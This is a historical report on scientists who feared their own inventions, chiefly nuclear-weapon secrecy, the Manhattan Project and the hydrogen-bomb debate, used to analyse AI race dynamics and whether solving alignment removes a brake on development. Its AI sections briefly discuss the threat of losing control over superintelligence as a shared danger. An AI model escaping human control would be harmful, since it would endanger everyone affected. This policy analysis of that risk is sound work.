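# Developers Who Feared Their Own Technology: Historical Cases of Restraint and Acceleration

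## How fear of one's own technology can slow work or speed it up

The makers of a powerful technology have often been the first to fear it, because they were the first to know what it could do. Physicists worried about an atomic bomb before any army had asked for one. In the 1970s, molecular biologists raised the alarm over their own experiments with DNA. Today, the heads of leading artificial intelligence companies publicly warn about the systems their companies sell.

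Some developers who feared their own technology stopped or slowed their work, others looked into the danger and carried on, and many worked faster. Restraint means not doing, delaying or limiting work that a developer could have done and had reason to do. Acceleration means starting earlier, spending more or taking more risk than the developer otherwise would have. Both terms compare what happened with what would have happened without the fear, which nobody can observe. For example, a company that spends a year testing a product may look cautious, but it was accelerating if it would have spent three years had no competitor been close behind.

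### Accident fear and rival fear

Accident fear is the fear that the technology will cause harm its makers do not intend. Rival fear is the fear that someone else will get the technology first or use it against you. One person can easily have both fears.

Suppose a chemist, Ines, has found a cheap fuel far stronger than petrol. Her calculations suggest that a full tank might explode without warning, and her factory is next to a town. She decides to make only a thimbleful at a time until she understands why. That evening, a colleague tells her that a laboratory in a hostile country has ordered the same unusual ingredients, and now she wants a working tank by spring. Both fears come from the fuel's strength, which would make an explosion worse and also make it more dangerous for the other country to be the only one with the fuel. New evidence of its power could therefore lead her to slow down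 or speed up.

Real developers describe the same dilemma. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same paragraph argued for slowing down. In a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland shares both fears but prioritizes them differently. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard for a deal with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

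Fear of a rival may also override fear of the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang on the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They suggest that similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than lag behind. This is a guess from analogy, though the Cold War is a reasonable comparison.

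Whether fear slows work or speeds it up depends a good deal on how far the harm would spread. If Ines's tank blows up, it kills her neighbours and leaves the other laboratory untouched. If the fire would also poison the air over both countries, it is a shared danger, meaning a harm that would fall on every competitor, whoever caused it. Finishing first would then no longer protect her, though she may still want to be first if she trusts her own care more than her competitors'. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) classes loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, as a shared danger, and contrasts it with nuclear weapons. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark similarly distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively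 if either one finishes.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that if a developer's rival is going to rush, rushing may well be the best response. If the rival is going to wait, the harm a catastrophe would do can make waiting the best response, even without a treaty to enforce it. This depends on what the competitors believe, because one who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does.

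### What a frightened developer can do

The simplest response is to stop working on the technology. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, after it became clear that Germany was no longer pursuing one. According to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), he knew that leaving would not change whether the Allies built or used the bomb. Carlsmith calls this "dropping out of the race" and gives reasons to do it even when it won't change the outcome. A developer may refuse to be the one who destroys humanity, even if someone else will, or may want to follow the policy they hope everyone in their position would follow.

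A developer gives up less by delaying work than by abandoning it. A developer who is ahead can slow down and spend the time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as the lead lasts. Leads in AI are short, and American frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest level of capability, are rarely more than a few months apart. For that reason, when Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, Amodei described the delay as "very substantial" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Longer delays require other developers to slow down too. They can do this through a moratorium, an agreed or ordered stop to a defined kind of work, usually until some condition is met. A moratorium raises the problem of verification, which is how one party can check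 that another is keeping the agreement.

Other responses to fear let the work continue. Developers can contain the danger, as biologists did in the 1970s by using sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They can also calculate whether the outcome they fear would happen. In 1946, physicists calculated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the air and concluded that it would not, and the weapons programme continued. A calculation barely delays the work if the answer is reassuring, and everyone on the project has a reason to hope that it will be.

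Secrecy and appeals to the state are harder to classify. A scientist who keeps a result secret slows down rivals, but also hides it from colleagues who might have spotted the danger in it. A government that heeds a warning may ban the work or fund a crash programme. Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, got a warning to President Roosevelt in 1939 and so helped bring about the American one. In 2026, computer scientists, more than 1,300 according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down.

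Some developers hurry, usually with an enemy in mind. The physicist John Wheeler worked on the atomic bomb, and his brother was killed fighting in Italy in 1944. According to Nielsen, when Wheeler was later asked whether the project should have ended when the Nazi threat did, he said he regretted not making the bomb faster.

### Telling whether fear was the reason

Showing that a developer exercised restraint takes more evidence than a scientist's fear and a stopped project. The research group AI Impacts sets a demanding standard in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harm. The group examines how much value the actor gave up and what caused the refusal. It looks for harms that would not have fallen directly on the actor, so a developer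 who stopped for fear of blowing herself up would not qualify. The rest of the standard is useful, but that exclusion is too strict for this report because a shared danger also threatens the developer.

The investigation has to begin with what the developer would have done otherwise. A funded plan or a competitor doing the same experiment helps to show that there was something to stop. The investigation must then consider what the developer gave up, because abandoning work that was about to be dropped anyway shows very little. If a laboratory gives up revenue or a lead, it shows that some other consideration outweighed them.

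The effect of fear also depends on whether the people who felt it had the power to decide. Scientists often advise while ministers, generals or investors decide, so the scientists' fear may be sincere and well documented but have no effect. A government may also end a programme for other reasons and cite the scientists' worries because they sound better.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the work was simply difficult or unprofitable. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, surveys dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, for widely varying reasons. Some developers thought, rightly or wrongly, that the technology would not work or would cost too much. In other cases the cause seems to have been infighting or diplomatic haggling, and in a few it was treaty commitments, public pressure or real concern about risk. Nuclear-powered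 aircraft were abandoned over both risk and cost, and it is not obvious how much each mattered. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, not because they feared the technology.

Scepticism of this kind can go too far. Maas warns that when a state gives up an important weapon because of its risks, later observers may wrongly conclude that the weapon was never viable, since the state would otherwise have raced to develop it. Observers who reason this way cannot recognise any case of restraint.

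Claims that fear sped up work need the same scrutiny as claims that fear slowed it. Curiosity, money and ambition also make people hurry, and warning that an enemy may get there first can help developers get funding. Fear of a rival sped up the work only if the work would have gone more slowly without the rival.

### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

Maas points out that people remember dangerous new weapons and vivid failures of arms control but largely forget technologies that were never built. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, because it was never built.

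A history that relies heavily on nuclear weapons may also make coming second in a technology race look more disastrous than it usually is. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, argues that people remember the nuclear race because nuclear weapons are an all-or-nothing technology. America's enemies had slightly worse planes when it invented stealth bombers, but they had only ordinary bombs when it invented the nuclear bomb.

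These distortions make restraint seem rarer than it was, but others make it seem more common. Researchers who look for examples of restraint, as Maas and AI Impacts do, will find some, but even a long list doesn't show how often frightened developers carried on. Scientists who hold a conference about their fears also leave plenty of records, whereas there are none of scientists who worry privately for a week and then run the experiment.

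These cases can show how fear stopped a project or failed to, but they can't establish how often it succeeds, because we rarely know the total number of projects whose developers were afraid. Nuclear weapons programmes are a partial exception. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 of them and abandoned most, though fear of the weapon was only one of the reasons. Some failures of restraint would also leave nobody to record them. If the physicists of 1946 had been wrong about whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, no historians would have survived to include the case.

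### The claim that solving alignment would remove a brake

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Some people doubt that progress on alignment makes the world safer, because they think fear of losing control of AI is one of the things slowing the race to build it. If they are right, solving alignment would remove that restraint.

Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI, or to allow others to, while a safety problem they understand (a "legible" one) remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or hard to grasp, so leaders may well deploy an AI without solving them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected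 value for preventing catastrophe, and that it is better to make illegible problems legible.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that alignment makes AI easier to sell. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. This method made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success helped set off a race for superintelligence. In his 2026 essay, Nielsen called much alignment work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies have a commercial reason to provide. He thinks the main danger is the destructive power AI would confer, whoever or whatever wields it, though he is not arguing for uncontrolled machines.

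Of the two arguments, only Dai's is about fear. Nielsen's point is that a better product sells faster, which holds whether or not its makers were afraid, so historical cases of worried physicists cannot settle it. Dai is right only if leaders are holding back because of the danger, would stop holding back once it looked solved, and would still face a serious problem that the extra time would have helped with. If fear of rivals would have overridden their caution anyway, removing that caution would not speed up the work much.

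A version of the claim also applies to governments. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states have good reason for mutual restraint because a race to superintelligence would risk great-power war, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could destroy liberal democracy. A reliable alignment method would reduce the risk of losing control but not the other two risks.

Critics have several replies. One commenter on Dai's post distrusted any argument for withholding a straightforward improvement because other people will react badly to it. Someone replied that people who build more capable AI defend their work in the same way. Dai also sets out a counterargument from Paul Christiano, who developed the feedback method behind ChatGPT. Christiano argues that the legible problems may have to be solved before the less legible ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's formal model, where two firms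 share the risk of disaster, faster progress in safety favours slowing down over racing.

Past cases can test parts of this. They can show whether people who feared their own technology held back, what it cost them, and what they did once the danger seemed to be under control. The main ones are these:

- Atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1950: fear of a German bomb started the work, and nearly everyone stayed after that fear had gone.
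- The burning atmosphere, 1942–1954: physicists ruled out one catastrophe by calculation, then badly misjudged the yield of a bomb.
- Biological weapons, 1969–1992: the United States gave up its programme while the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its own.
- Recombinant DNA, made by joining pieces from different organisms, 1971–1982: biologists halted some of their experiments, then resumed them under rules for containment.
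- Gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, 2011–2026: virologists paused first, and the US government later withheld money.
- Mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, 2024–2026: scientists who had been working towards it published a warning and gave up the work.
- AI developers, 2014–2026: people who feared AI founded companies to build it, and years later some of those companies paused for a matter of weeks.

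## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1950: fear of a rival and scientists' objections

Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist, who had recently fled the Nazis for England, thought of the chain reaction. If a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) could make a nucleus give off two more, each of those could set off another nucleus, and the energy released would multiply. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists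 thought, correctly, that the reactions he then had in mind wouldn't work. They also suspected him of wanting the patent for the money and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process soon named fission. If the splitting also released neutrons, uranium might sustain Szilard's chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

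On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group. Szilard warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", but he didn't ask Joliot to withhold anything. He wrote only that he might send a cable if American physicists agreed on a policy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on other business and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

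Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing in New York. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then argued about whether the journal should print them. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, wanted secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

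Szilard's friends then drew up a proper plan, which the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. In the meantime, physicists would share their results privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Within days two prominent British physicists had promised support, a rival group in Washington had agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr had gone along despite doubting that the plan would work, which left only the French still to agree.

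Joliot and his colleagues had several reasons to refuse, according to Weart. Joliot believed in open science. The group could hardly imagine everyone keeping to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of German hands. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group already had their result, so the secret seemed to be out. Joliot cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". He later wrote that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. The incomplete pact did fail, mainly because his own laboratory stayed out of it.

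On 7 April the French sent a second paper, estimating that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. It prompted a British physicist to warn his government and three German scientists to write to theirs, and it may have helped start Soviet work. Weart judges that the secrecy plan failed "disastrously". That seems too strong, because the German programme that publication led to never came near a bomb, though nobody could have known this in 1939.

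The second attempt to restrict publication on fission went better. French, British and German scientists stopped publishing when war began in September 1939, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded others to hold back theirs. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publication, since they still had to establish their reputations. The US government's uranium committee would not act, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, took the initiative, much as the admiral had suggested, and wrote to journal editors, persuading them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks physicists controlled everything published on fission in the United States, more than a year before the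 country entered the war.

Two of the withheld results were especially important. The first was a measurement by Fermi and a student showing that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing them. Szilard wanted the measurement kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Columbia's senior physicist, George Pegram, sided with Szilard. Later in 1940 German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and they never had enough of it. The second was a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton, who had worked out that a reactor should turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also fission. That element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

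Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That depends on whether a lack of physics knowledge was holding Germany back. Alex Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, argues that it was not. German scientists knew what plutonium was, and in 1942 German army experts estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium, which was about right. In his account, they passed up the bomb because it looked too risky and expensive to attempt in wartime. A good moderator would have made their reactor easier to build, but they would still have lacked the factories needed for a bomb.

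The censorship also failed to keep all the research secret. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists who hadn't seen the connection with bombs published the first step towards plutonium, and Stalin knew of the British project by September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz's (2025) review of attempts to draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports Katja Grace's conclusion that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success but made physicists more alert to the uses of their work.

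Szilard wanted friendly laboratories to continue their experiments without hostile ones learning about them. He never proposed stopping the experiments. The restraint he sought was in publishing, and it was, if anything, a way of winning the race.

### How the fear of a German bomb started the Allied ones

In the summer of 1939 Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein, whose name would get it read. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) warned that a bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, and asked for a supply of uranium and money "to speed up the experimental work". The last paragraph gave the evidence about Germany, which was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

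Roosevelt heard about the letter on 11 October from Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend. At first he worried about the money, but by breakfast the next day he was persuaded. According to Gosling (2010) in *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such bombs. Even so, the letter alone had little effect. The committee Roosevelt set up, the same one that left censorship to the physicists, did little for a year and a half.

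In March 1940, two more refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, gave the British a reason to hurry. They calculated in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, would be enough for a bomb. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, so their estimate made a bomb look far easier to build than it was. They admitted that they had no information that anyone in Germany had had the same idea. But they reasoned that the theory was all in print, that no shelter would protect a city, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another. They therefore urged Britain to start production at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb, which they thought it might not want to use because so many civilians would die.

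Their fear rested almost entirely on what a capable rival could do, since they had no evidence of what it was doing. The MAUD Committee (1941), the British group set up to examine the idea, reached the same conclusion after starting with "more skepticism than belief". It estimated that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. By then, two years after Szilard's letter to Joliot, the case for a bomb no longer depended on Germany. The committee wrote that even if the war ended first, the effort would not be wasted unless the world disarmed completely, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon.

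A draft of the British report reached Washington in July 1941 and gave Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American war research, a case for the bomb that their own scientists had not made. Conant had wanted to shelve uranium work until the war ended. But in September he concluded that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first", as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014). By late 1942 the US Army, under General Leslie Groves, had taken over the work, which became the Manhattan Project.

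### A race against a rival who was barely running

By the end of 1942, the Germans had judged that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built the industry needed to make a bomb. Wellerstein regards the American decision as the unusual one, since the Americans were guessing that a bomb could be built in time and barely managed it. One reason he gives for the German failure is that the Germans "lacked the fear of an Allied project that the Allies had of them". Statements by captured German physicists support this. When Walter Gerlach was asked in August 1945 what he had known of enemy work on uranium, he replied "Absolutely nothing", in a conversation quoted in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013).

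Some people have argued that the Allies could have learned early that Germany was not building a bomb, and stopped their own work. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), three German physicists visiting the heavy-water plant in Norway in the summer of 1942 secretly told the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb, and a British source reported much the same. This popular account leaves open how much of the news reached the Americans. It is also unclear why they should have believed it, since a country that was building a bomb would have had every reason to send the same message.

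Preston (2017) gives the usual reply, that the Allies had only fragments of intelligence and had to allow for the worst. They had good reason to worry. German scientists had discovered fission and started work on uranium early, and HistoryNet notes how quickly the Germans rebuilt the Norwegian plant after an Allied raid. I find it hard to fault anyone for continuing the work in 1942 or 1943 on that evidence.

 

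By the end of 1944 that reply no longer worked. Groves had set up an intelligence mission, codenamed Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and look for German physicists and their papers. On 25 November 1944 it entered Strasbourg, where the Germans had set up a nuclear laboratory. According to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), the mission's scientific chief, Samuel Goudsmit, learned from the physicists' letters that as late as that August the Germans had only just begun serious work on a reactor and had separated no useful amount of uranium-235. Goudsmit put them "about as far as we were in 1940". Bush told Eisenhower's chief of staff that there would be no German bomb, so the army could take another two years to win the war if it needed to.

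Even then the Americans took precautions. On 18 December the agent Moe Berg sat through a lecture by Werner Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket and instructions to shoot him if he seemed close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing to alarm him. In March 1945 Groves still wrote only that the evidence "tends to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us". But months before Germany surrendered, the people in charge had good reason to think the danger of a German bomb had passed, and the project did not slow down.

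By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan and had spent most of the project's eventual cost of about $2 billion, and Groves, in a *Memorandum* to Secretary of War Stimson, expected the first uranium bomb around 1 August 1945. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. Apart from a brief alarm in 1942 about setting fire to the atmosphere, the fears behind the project had always been about who else might get the bomb.

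Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British mission, left the project in December 1944. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that he had joined only to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He was shocked when Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, told him that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He left on Christmas Eve after agreeing not to tell his colleagues why.

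Rotblat also tried to explain why the others stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity: people wanted to see whether their calculations were right and would leave the debate over the bomb's use until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He was writing forty years later and is the only source for Groves's remark, but his explanation is believable. None of his colleagues' reasons concerned Germany, so good news about Germany gave them no reason to leave.

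Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had more time to worry because their main work was finished sooner. In June 1945 a committee there, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, sent the Franck Report to Washington. The report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly, because Soviet physicists knew the basic science and could repeat the American work within a few years. A surprise attack on Japan would therefore start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent one. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It added that if the government thought international control was hopeless, it had even more reason to keep the bomb secret, because other countries would race harder once they knew that it worked.

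Four senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. Teller considered helping, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves kept the petition from reaching Truman in time. The Chicago scientists, who had asked for restraint in using the bomb but not in building it, by then had very little influence over its use or development.

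Wellerstein objects to the popular story of a close race because people use it "to paper over the moral questions on the American side". His objection is strongest for the last eight months of the project, because the fear of Germany that led the Allies to start it can't explain why they finished it.

### The failure of international control

After Hiroshima, officials in Washington briefly took seriously the idea of giving up the bomb. In March 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer doing most of the technical thinking, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough because a country could too easily switch a peaceful plant to making weapons. Under its proposal, only the authority could legally run such plants, so it would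 be a violation for anyone else even to build one.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons, then settle controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support it had no practical chance of taking effect.

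Historians disagree about how close the Baruch Plan came to succeeding. In Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion was reasonable, since the Americans would have kept their bombs and their know-how while the Soviets opened up their territory. A fairer offer would probably have failed too, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

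The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Houghton notes that American experts had thought 1953 the earliest probable date. They had badly underestimated the Soviet program within five years of badly overestimating Germany's.

### The scientists' case against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which Teller had been promoting since 1942. The weapon would use an atomic bomb to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release far more energy than an atomic bomb alone. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether it should start an all-out effort to build one. Oppenheimer chaired the group, which included Conant, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi.

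The General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none of the eight members present would support the proposal. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he disliked the prospect but could not conclude that the country should refrain.

Part of the objection was technical. The bomb would probably need tritium, a form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make in place of other materials, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. Although it opposed the bomb, the committee gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" better than even odds of success within five years. Its main concern was the scale of the explosion. If the fuel could be ignited, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone liked, limited only by the difficulty of delivering the bomb.

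All eight hoped to avoid developing the weapon, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop it. They wrote that the danger to mankind would "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide". They also feared the worldwide effects of radioactivity from even a few such bombs, which would have harmed the attacker too. They answered the argument that the Russians might build one by saying that an American programme would not deter them, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs could respond to a Soviet attack about as well as a Super could. They thought the United States could set an example by holding back.

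Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon in harsher terms, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a softer policy in which the president would invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build it. The pledge might not need inspectors, because any programme would have to lead to a test, which other countries could probably detect from a distance. This was a better answer to the problem of verification than anything in the Baruch Plan, because it didn't require Stalin to let anyone in. Fermi told the 1954 hearing into Oppenheimer's loyalty that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born", a phrase that heads his testimony in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

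In the same report, the committee recommended looking into ways to produce more bomb material and stepping up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not calling for disarmament. Its members could turn down the Super partly because the United States was so well armed without it. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that their opposition had not been unqualified and permanent, but when a lawyer read him the sentence that a super bomb "should never be produced", he conceded that it "opposed the program", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

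### Teller's reply and Truman's decision

Teller and the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb. They argued that Soviet scientists could build it, that American restraint would not stop Stalin, and that a Soviet monopoly would leave the United States open to blackmail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that such a monopoly would be intolerable. Teller also wrote in *Back to the Laboratories*, an article of March 1950, that a scientist's job was to find out how the laws of nature work, and that others should decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb.

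The two sides disagreed more about what would happen if only Moscow had the hydrogen bomb than about how terrible the weapon was. Oppenheimer's majority thought atomic bombs would be enough to deter an attack. Teller and the Joint Chiefs thought they would not be enough, or that it would be reckless to rely on them.

In a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that they could not make the final decision on the hydrogen bomb themselves. Three of them, including Lilienthal, now the chairman, opposed going ahead. Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, who met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By the usual account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, was told that they could, and said that in that case there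 was no choice. He announced the same day that work on the bomb would continue.

When Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, he passed over most of what the committee had written. The advisers had conceded that the Russians might succeed and had explained why the United States could tolerate it. He also passed over Fermi and Rabi's proposal that nations pledge not to develop the bomb, and nobody put it to Moscow. Several of the objectors then helped to build the bomb. Fermi worked on the calculations at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. Hans Bethe, who had turned Teller down in 1949, joined after the Korean War began. He later said he had hoped to prove that the bomb was impossible, but a test succeeded in November 1952.

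### Would Stalin have held back?

The Soviet Union was further along than the committee had supposed. Soviet physicists had been studying fusion weapons since 1946, partly with information from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked at Los Alamos. In 1948 Igor Tamm assembled a group in Moscow that included the young Andrei Sakharov. Within months Sakharov thought of a design that layered fusion fuel with uranium. The government ordered full development on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing suggests that the announcement sped up the Soviet program, which was already under way. The Soviets tested Sakharov's design in August 1953 and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

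Sakharov, who later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, discussed the American debate over the hydrogen bomb in his *Memoirs*. He had much sympathy for Oppenheimer but thought that Teller had understood the Soviet leadership better. Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, already understood what the weapon could do, and in his view nothing would have made them give it up. He thought they would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness and continued either way.

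That counts heavily against the hope of leading by example, but less against the committee's other argument, that the United States would have been safe even if the Soviets went ahead. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, defended that argument in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). The United States had a large lead in atomic bombs, and in November 1952 it tested a pure fission bomb with a yield of about 500 kilotons, more than thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. York concluded that the country could have waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb and caught up before the delay did any harm.

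York knew in hindsight how slowly the Soviet programme had moved, while Truman had just seen it beat the American forecast by four years. Sakharov was writing decades later about leaders he had served as a junior physicist, but his opinion is still the best evidence of how Stalin would have answered Fermi and Rabi.

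## The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, 1942–1954

For a short time in 1942, some of the physicists working on the atomic bomb feared that it would set fire to the air and kill everyone on Earth. Such a fire would have killed the Allies as well as the Germans, so beating Germany to the bomb was no reason to risk it.

Edward Teller raised the idea that summer at Berkeley, where Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a small group of theorists to judge whether a fission bomb would work. As Serber (1992) recalls in *The Los Alamos Primer*, the group soon treated that question as settled and moved on to Teller's hydrogen bomb. Teller then asked what the heat of a fission explosion would do to the air. Hans Bethe, who was there, recalled the discussion in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He said Teller pointed out that air contains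 nitrogen and that two nitrogen nuclei could react and release a lot of energy, then asked, "Couldn't that happen?"

### How air might burn

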